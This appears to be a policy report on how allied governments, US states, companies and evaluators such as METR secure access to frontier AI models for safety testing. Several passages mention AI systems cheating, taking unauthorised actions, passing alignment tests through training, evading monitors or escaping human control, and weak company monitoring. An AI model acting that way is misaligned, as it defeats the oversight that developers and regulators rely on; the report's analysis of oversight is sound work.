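Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office.

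Kyle presented the new name as a logical next step and said the institute's work would not change. Many commentators saw it as a signal to the Trump administration, whose vice president had just been in Paris criticising the focus on AI safety. The timing supports that reading, but Kyle's explanation is also plausible, because the institute had been testing cyber, chemical and biological dangers since its first year. The US institute kept "safety" in its title until June, so Britain was not copying an American name.

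The change had only modest drawbacks, because other British bodies can study bias and the institute's own research stayed broader than its new name suggests. For example, the AI Security Institute has since published large experiments on how AI models persuade people.

The British government then tried to tie its AI programmes to those of the United States. Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The preamble of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* calls the two countries each other's "most trusted security and defense partners". According to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026), the AI part included joint research, exports of data centres and models, and shared work on standards.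 It also provided for closer work between the two governments' testing bodies. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and other companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal.

The deal was vulnerable because its text made it depend on "substantive progress" towards a wider trade deal that the two governments had signed in May, according to IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. The Americans objected to Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces, which raises about £800 million a year. They also disliked the Online Safety Act, which makes technology companies protect users from harmful content, and British rules on American farm products.

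The US suspended its Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain in December 2025, three months after the signing. British officials said the Americans had pushed for concessions outside the technology partnership (Washington Examiner, *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*, 2025). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume, and the British government said it wanted to restart talks soon (TRT World, *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*). The pause disrupted the deal's timetable. A working group led by ministers was due to meet by April 2026, and both governments were to review progress every year, according to the business lobby group CBI (*UK US Tech Prosperity Deal*).

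Talks restarted in early 2026 but had produced no agreement on the digital tax or online safety by late October. By then companies had abandoned some of the promised investment, Kirkwood writes, and the US government had threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

Britain also changed prime minister during the talks, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026. Burnham had suggested that he would enforce technology regulation more strongly. Days before he took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). His government has said that it will discuss the digital tax, and reportedly wants to replace it only once a global solution exists. Kirkwood infers from this that Burnham may make concessions to avoid tariffs,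 though the tax was still in force when she wrote.

BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a commentary from a British research institute, describes the relationship as unequal. It argues that Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive after leaving the EU, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many. This helps explain why Washington could suspend the deal with little loss to itself, giving up some cooperation on AI to gain bargaining power over a tax unrelated to model testing.

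Military cooperation has done better. In September 2026 the UK and US defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, which will work partly on protecting critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). In the same month the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from British testers, so good relations between the defence ministries evidently didn't protect testing access that depended on another part of the US government.

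### Building testing capacity at home

Britain has spent far more on a government testing body than any other US ally. Its institute has a budget of roughly £60 million a year, about eight times the US body's $10 million. It employs more than a hundred technical experts, as AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, about twice that annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

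The Treasury said the wider package was meant to cut Britain's dependence on other countries. The package includes £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI companies, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in British infrastructure. Narayan said in the announcement that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The government did not name the United States. It announced the money two weeks after Washington dropped its request to delay British testing, but ministers have not said that the dispute influenced the budget.

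Other allies started later or with much less money. These are the figures that their governments gave when they set the bodies up.

| Country | Official figure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | November 2024 |
| Australia | A$29.9 million to establish an institute | December 2025 |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned by the end of 2025 | November 2024 |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the university centre that later became its institute | 2022 |

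Canada's funding is about US$7 million a year, not far below the US body's budget. But the US body can also borrow specialists from nuclear weapons laboratories, and Canada has no such laboratories. A small institute can still matter, as Singapore's did when it helped lead all three of the International Network's joint exercises. Australia took part in the Network for more than a year before it had its own institute.

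Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom to choose its methods and publish its findings, the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. A government can pay for most of the practical means and continuity, but funding can't secure access to an unreleased model if the developer or the developer's government refuses.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has this problem in a milder form. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are good value while they last, but they are a poor example of how to reduce dependence. Adan and colleagues treat credits from a provider as only partial control over infrastructure, because the provider can withdraw them.

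Domestic capacity also depends on an ally's own politics. The British institute is part of a government department and has no statute of its own, so a future chancellor could cut it in a single budget. It has so far kept its support under one Conservative and two Labour prime ministers.

### Agreements with American companies

Governments that doubt the US government will keep cooperating can make agreements directly with AI developers. Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic on the day it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and another with OpenAI in July 2025. The institute has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. Japan's AI safety institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, when the company opened an office in Tokyo.

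Developers have reasons besides goodwill to take part. They get skilled testers for free, and a company that wants to sell to a foreign government gains from letting that government's experts examine its product first.

Burnham has relied heavily on such contacts. On 28 November 2026 he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of AI progress, and he planned to speak to OpenAI's Sam Altman within days. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the British institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He could only ask, whereas the US Commerce Secretary had made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide in June, within a few hours, by sending one letter.

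This strategy creates a conflict of interest. Britain wants the same companies to build data centres, supply credits to its laboratories and submit to its tests. Adan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access, even if nobody censors them. There is no sign that the British institute has softened a finding, and its 2026 reports on cheating and unauthorised actions were unfavourable to the developers.

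Better-drafted agreements between Britain and AI companies could make it harder for a company to withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Britain could ask for a minimum number of days of access to each model, or for written reasons when a company withholds one. Neither term would help against a US ban, because an agreement with a foreign government does not exempt an American company from a US licence requirement.

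### Legal powers over models sold locally

The EU has gone furthest in replacing goodwill with law. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models placed on the European market, wherever the company providing them is based. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order, poses such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

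The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk
- require access for that purpose through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code
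- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In 2026, EU legislators postponed the separate deadlines for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

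The US testing body and the British institute have none of these powers. South Korea has adopted a lighter version of the European approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets safety duties for the most computing-intensive models, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

The Trump administration has pressed the EU to scale back its digital rules. Trump warned in a February 2025 memorandum that the United States would investigate foreign taxes and regulations that discriminated against American companies and respond with tariffs, as Kirkwood recounts. That April, the US mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules in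 general, and named the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets.

The EU published the code in July 2025 anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Some commentators attribute the later delay for high-risk systems to American pressure, but the technical standards were late, so the delay isn't good evidence that the pressure worked. The EU has kept its powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for safety testing.

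Those powers apply only if a company offers its model in Europe, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The Act also gives the AI Office no general right to test a model before launch, so early access depends on negotiation with the developer.

A direct conflict between EU and US rules would be harder still. If the EU demanded access to a model already on sale in Europe and the US required a licence to provide that access, a developer without a licence could not obey both. Its easiest option would be to withdraw the model from Europe. European users would lose the product, and the AI Office would have no model to evaluate.

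The AI Office also needs people who can use its powers. It reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but most do not test models. The Commission set aside about €9 million to hire contractors to evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. By early December 2026, the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so it had had little time to learn how to use them.

Unlike the EU, Britain had passed no binding law on the most powerful AI models by December 2026, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing them. Ministers had delayed a bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, according to press reports in February 2025. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit it to a law on frontier models. Such a law would give the British institute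 a legal right to what it now has to request, for models on sale in Britain, but it could also reopen the trade dispute that stopped the technology deal.

### Cooperating without the United States

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will exchange information on frontier models and develop compatible standards. The two governments agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they set no date for a first joint test.

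Allied governments plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, so they don't have to build a new secure channel. This limits how independent they can be, because intelligence partners normally need the originating country's permission to pass information on. Britain could tell Canada what its own testers had found, but would need US permission to share what it had learned from the Americans in confidence.

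A month later Britain signed a statement with Norway, which does not belong to the International Network. The two countries intend to share good testing practice and knowledge of what advanced models can do, and to cooperate on computing infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and depends on each side's available resources, so either government could abandon it as easily as the US government could abandon its own memoranda.

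The British government has been moving closer to the EU too. In June 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, proposed a technology partnership with the EU along the lines of the American deal (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). He presented it as an addition to the American deal. *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that by late November industry had welcomed proposals for a UK–EU digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity. BISI had predicted after the US suspension that Britain would look more to European and Asian partners.

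### Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has made the most explicit case for a coalition. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together, and that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the large cloud companies. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered like-minded ministers on 18 September to discuss AI safety. Three days later, at the UN General Assembly, Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Canada also joined the Paris Call in November.

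These are stated plans for cooperation, and Canada has not said that it wants to exclude the United States. A coalition's role is less settled, and three versions of it have support from governments or researchers.

**A shared testing service** would be the quickest to start. Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening the British institute's expertise to other countries. A government with three or four specialists could draw on more than a hundred, and need not write its own cyber tests. But every government using the service would miss whatever the British institute misses, and the institute's agreements with developers might bar it from sharing what it learns from unreleased models.

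Supporters of **joint bargaining** argue that middle powers could together ask for early access to test American AI models in return for reliable supplies and open markets. These countries buy a large share of American AI services, and some make things that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. However, a threat to withhold supplies or close markets would be hard to carry out. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in their export, and Japan and South Korea have promised to cooperate with the United States on supply chains under Pax Silica. Threatening trade would also invite the tariffs that these countries have been trying to avoid.

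**Building frontier models together** would remove the need to ask for access to American ones. It is the most complete answer to the access problem and by far the most expensive, because the coalition would need a model close to the American frontier and would have to keep paying for new ones. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a fund for very large AI computing centres and compared it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries share.

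A shared testing service seems the most realistic of the three because it needs only money and staff that Britain has already committed. It would help allies test models, but it would not give them a new way to obtain them.

Burnham's larger plan includes the United States. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Governments would accept that humans must be able to see when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must report risks and incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, and that AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. The British institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

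A G20 compact would be much more valuable than another agreement between allies, because it would cover the United States and China, the governments with authority over nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so either government could block the compact or reduce it to general phrases. Of the compact's demands, the United States is most likely to resist independent checks, given the administration's objections to the UN panel.

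### If the United States ended all sharing tomorrow

If the US government stopped sharing anything on AI safety with foreign governments, the cutoff could be mild or severe. In the mild version, CAISI and other US agencies would stop exchanging results, methods and staff, but companies could still decide for themselves. In the severe version, the US government would also forbid American companies to give anyone abroad access to their closed models, as it did for two models in June 2026.

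| | Mild version: US agencies stop sharing | Severe version: companies must stop too |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unreleased and released models, through its agreements with developers | Open-weight models, and any closed models from non-American developers that agree |
| EU | Models on sale in Europe, using the AI Act's powers | Open-weight models, and European developers' models under the AI Act |
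| Kenya | Released models through ordinary paid access, and open-weight models if it can get computing power | Open-weight models only, probably on a partner's computers |

In the mild version of a US shift, Britain would notice little at first, because its institute has its own software, tests and arrangements with developers. But it would lose the American results it uses to check its own, and the advice of US security specialists on questions where the useful knowledge is secret. The loss would be most noticeable in fields such as nuclear security, where Britain could not simply hire replacements.

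A severe US shift would shut British testers out of the most important models. They could still download leading open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. The AI Security Institute says open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

If an American company launched a model that was much better at hacking on 1 January, British testers might therefore have to wait until between May and August for a downloadable model with the same level of skill. If criminals got hold of the closed model, British hospitals and banks would face attackers with that skill sooner. The testers would also learn nothing about the American model's safeguards, because the downloadable model would come from another developer and have different ones. Google DeepMind does some of its work in London, but Britain could not count on access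 to its models, because an American parent company owns them and partly runs them from the United States.

The EU would suffer least in the mild version, because its access comes from European law rather than American cooperation. The AI Office could still demand documents from OpenAI or Google and evaluate a model on sale in Europe. It would have more trouble designing good tests without American methods, and would rely on British software and hired contractors.

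In the severe version, most of the AI Act's powers would remain in place, but there would be much less to use them on. If American companies withdrew their models, the AI Office could still fully examine those of Mistral and other European developers, but none of these developers leads the field. It could also download open-weight models, including American ones already published, since a later order can't delete copies in other countries.

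**Kenya** would start from a much weaker position, because there is no record of its institute running a model in the Network's exercises. In the mild version, its researchers could buy ordinary access to a released American model and test it on their own fraud tasks. This would be fairly cheap and could show whether the model helps scammers who write in Kiswahili. It would not show what the model could do without its safeguards, because paying customers don't get versions without them.

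In the severe version, Kenya would have only open-weight models. It could run small ones on one good computer, but the largest need many expensive chips. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data or funding never became more than partly independent. Kenya would probably have to send its tasks to Singapore or Britain again and wait for the results.

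Britain could reduce that dependence before any American decision by giving Kenya's institute a guaranteed block of computing time and letting its staff run the models themselves. In November, Burnham offered the British institute's "capabilities and expertise", which could include such help, but he did not say which countries would benefit or who would pay.

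## US states, companies and private evaluators as substitutes

When federal policy changes, states, companies and private evaluators can keep some American AI safety work going. States can require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. Companies can test and limit their own models, and private evaluators can check a company's claims if the company gives them access. None of them fully replaces a federal testing body, because states don't test models, companies have a stake in their own results, and private evaluators lack classified knowledge and the legal power to demand access.

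### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, eight months into Trump's second term, and described it as a blueprint for other states. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that certain developers must:

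- publish a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models
- publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents.

The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the draft imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to narrow it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. They brought the act much closer to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, cut the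 maximum penalties by 90%.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Developers with the strictest duties | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Body that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

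New York gave its financial regulator the power to write further rules, so the regulator can adapt the duties without a new act. According to Davis Polk, a new office there may also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. A later federal system could therefore take over incident reporting from the state without a dispute.

Neither state has a laboratory for testing frontier models, and neither law gives officials a general right to examine a model before its release. The developers run and pay for the tests, and the states need only enough staff to read the results and pursue violations. This costs the states little, but their officials depend on what the developers choose to measure. A $1 million fine is also a small penalty, at less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face the strictest duties. Such a company may worry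 more about bad publicity or an employee reporting a false statement.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration began trying to limit state AI laws before New York's was final. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a Justice Department task force to sue states.

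The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its argument that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state AI law. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Its claim about agencies is a little too broad, because an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it that power. The administration could also persuade a court that a state law is unconstitutional, for example because the law burdens trade between states too heavily.

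Congress has a much clearer power to override, or preempt, state laws, but has been reluctant to use it on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state regulation for three years and put federal transparency rules in its place. The draft would still let state attorneys general request the reports of companies' outside auditors, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

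Trahan's support didn't win over her party. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to a new danger that Congress had missed.

Supporters of preemption worry that developers will face fifty conflicting sets of rules. That is a reasonable concern about AI law in general, since states also regulate chatbots, hiring software and much else. The concern is weaker for frontier safety laws, because New York rewrote its act to resemble California's.

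Anthropic has been on both sides of this dispute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company played a key role in passing SB 53 and wanted a stronger version. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and for that reason *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

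No federal statute had overridden either state's frontier law by early December 2026. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the midterm results to leave the mix of state laws in place for now, though the results could lead to a federal standard. State laws are therefore well protected against a change of president, but a new Congress under either party could override them.

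### What a state can offer another country

The Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent for compacts with foreign powers. States still cooperate with foreign governments, mostly through looser arrangements. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and when the first Trump administration sued to break the link, a federal court ruled for California in 2020. But in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's diplomacy.

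An agreement for California to send AI incident reports to the UK government could face the same objection if the White House opposed it. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the federal government, the governor, legislators and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

Foreign testers can still read everything that developers have to publish. From 2027, California's emergency office must also produce a yearly anonymised summary of incidents. The British institute could learn from these documents which dangers a developer tested for and which it ignored. However, the documents don't provide access to a model for testing, and they would be a poor substitute for a private warning about an unreleased one.

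### How company promises have changed

The promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit remained in place after Trump returned to office, because they had never depended on Biden's order. Californian law now reinforces the promise to publish risk thresholds by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework. Each company still decides whether to keep its promise to hold back a model that exceeds those thresholds, and Anthropic has loosened its version.

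Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, a third version dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this in a list of complaints about the company that October. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, Mowshowitz reports. He also defended the underlying strategy of staying at the frontier so that Anthropic's safety practices put pressure on competitors.

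This defence has some merit. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the most capable models will come from companies that take less care. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. A promise to pause is most useful to outsiders when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when a company will most want flexibility.

Calvin also criticised Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", saying it was weaker than the scaling policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei gave the same defence. The two documents show a weakness in SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. More ambitious promises in that framework carry more legal risk, so a company has a reason to put them in another document.

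Companies sometimes slow down AI training without a legal duty to do so. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning in 2026 after incidents involving misbehaving AI systems. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The companies decided for themselves how long to slow down.

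Shared industry bodies make cooperation easier but don't remove this discretion. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Members fund the Forum and can leave it, and foreign governments have no seat on it. In the September 2026 accord with the White House, companies also promised to work with outside evaluators.

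For a foreign government, companies are unavoidable partners but also the organisations it needs to check. Independent evaluators could help with that.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is an American non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. It has relied on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR internal models and non-public information without any government requiring them to. METR used these for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside the four companies.

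Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its own models. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the models, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and Anthropic's report alone would probably not have convinced it.

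One section of Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that the company had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse. It deserves credit for admitting this, though an outsider with access might have found the gap sooner.

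METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report under very different conditions. It first published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Two weeks later, it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) and a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

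| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in the longer study |
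| METR's conclusion | Risk was probably low, but the evidence was weak | Risk was low, but models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about misalignment, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and METR put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

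The internal version also contained examples, missing from the public version, that led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that had only the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably.

By November METR had access to much more information but could publish less of it. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to withhold details of how AI speeds up research, which competitors could copy. METR was free to share its main conclusions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

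### How independent is an embedded evaluator?

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and office space and can use the same sort of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The October review was published after this announcement but under the older terms.

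Anthropic gave up its veto under the new arrangement, but it can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to Sizov's Ukrainian report (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

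Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

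The point about authority is stronger than the one about social ties. Anthropic could end METR's access because it disliked the findings and suffer mainly in reputation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners for that reason. The social ties are a real conflict of interest, but METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in its published reviews, including before it gained the new access. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

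More access also won't settle how to measure the risk. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no established way to test whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may also require access to the model's weights.

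Anthropic works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They add expertise, but private organisations can't normally get help from the nuclear weapons laboratories or the National Security Agency, as the US testing body can. METR can judge whether an AI agent might evade its monitors, but it is much less able to judge whether an answer about warhead design is dangerous.

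METR could still be very useful to allied governments. They can use its published findings without US government permission, and they could pay it to train their testers or help design their tests. The EU would benefit most, because its AI Office can appoint outside experts and has the legal power that METR lacks. But confidentiality agreements with developers would limit what METR could contribute, and a new US export directive like the one in June could bar any foreign nationals on its staff from accessing the models.

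Private evaluators could also come to depend on the US government for funding. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on donors and companies. But if it came only from the US government, a new administration could cut it as easily as the federal testing body's budget, so evaluators would be more secure if several governments funded them.

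## What Congress can secure and what elections can change

Congress had not written CAISI, the US testing body, into law by 8 December 2026, although members of both parties had tried. Four proposals from that year would do so. Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the *American Leadership in AI Act*. Jay Obernolte wrote the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* with Lori Trahan and sponsored the much shorter *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363).

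### Four ways to codify CAISI

| | Future of AI Innovation Act | American Leadership in AI Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Lieu (D) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Obernolte (R), with co-sponsors from both parties |
| Main duties | Develop voluntary tests and guidance for companies and agencies | Research how to measure AI safety and reliability | Evaluate US and foreign models, and license private auditors | Evaluate US and adversaries' frontier models, and make voluntary testing agreements |
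| Money authorised | No sum in the CAISI section | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 |
| Foreign partners | Must coordinate with allied counterparts | May work with allies' organisations | Must coordinate with allied counterparts | May share information and exchange staff, except with adversaries |
| Latest status | Introduced as S. 3952 | Bill text dated April 2026 | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026 |

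H.R. 9363 has made the most progress. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee backed it unanimously a week later but put off a decision on funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the 15-person limit on technical experts it could hire on special terms, with pay up to the vice president's salary.

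The Great American draft already included the $100 million. It would also let CAISI collect fees from auditors and large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Fees could make CAISI less dependent on annual budget negotiations, but would make it partly dependent on the companies it examines.

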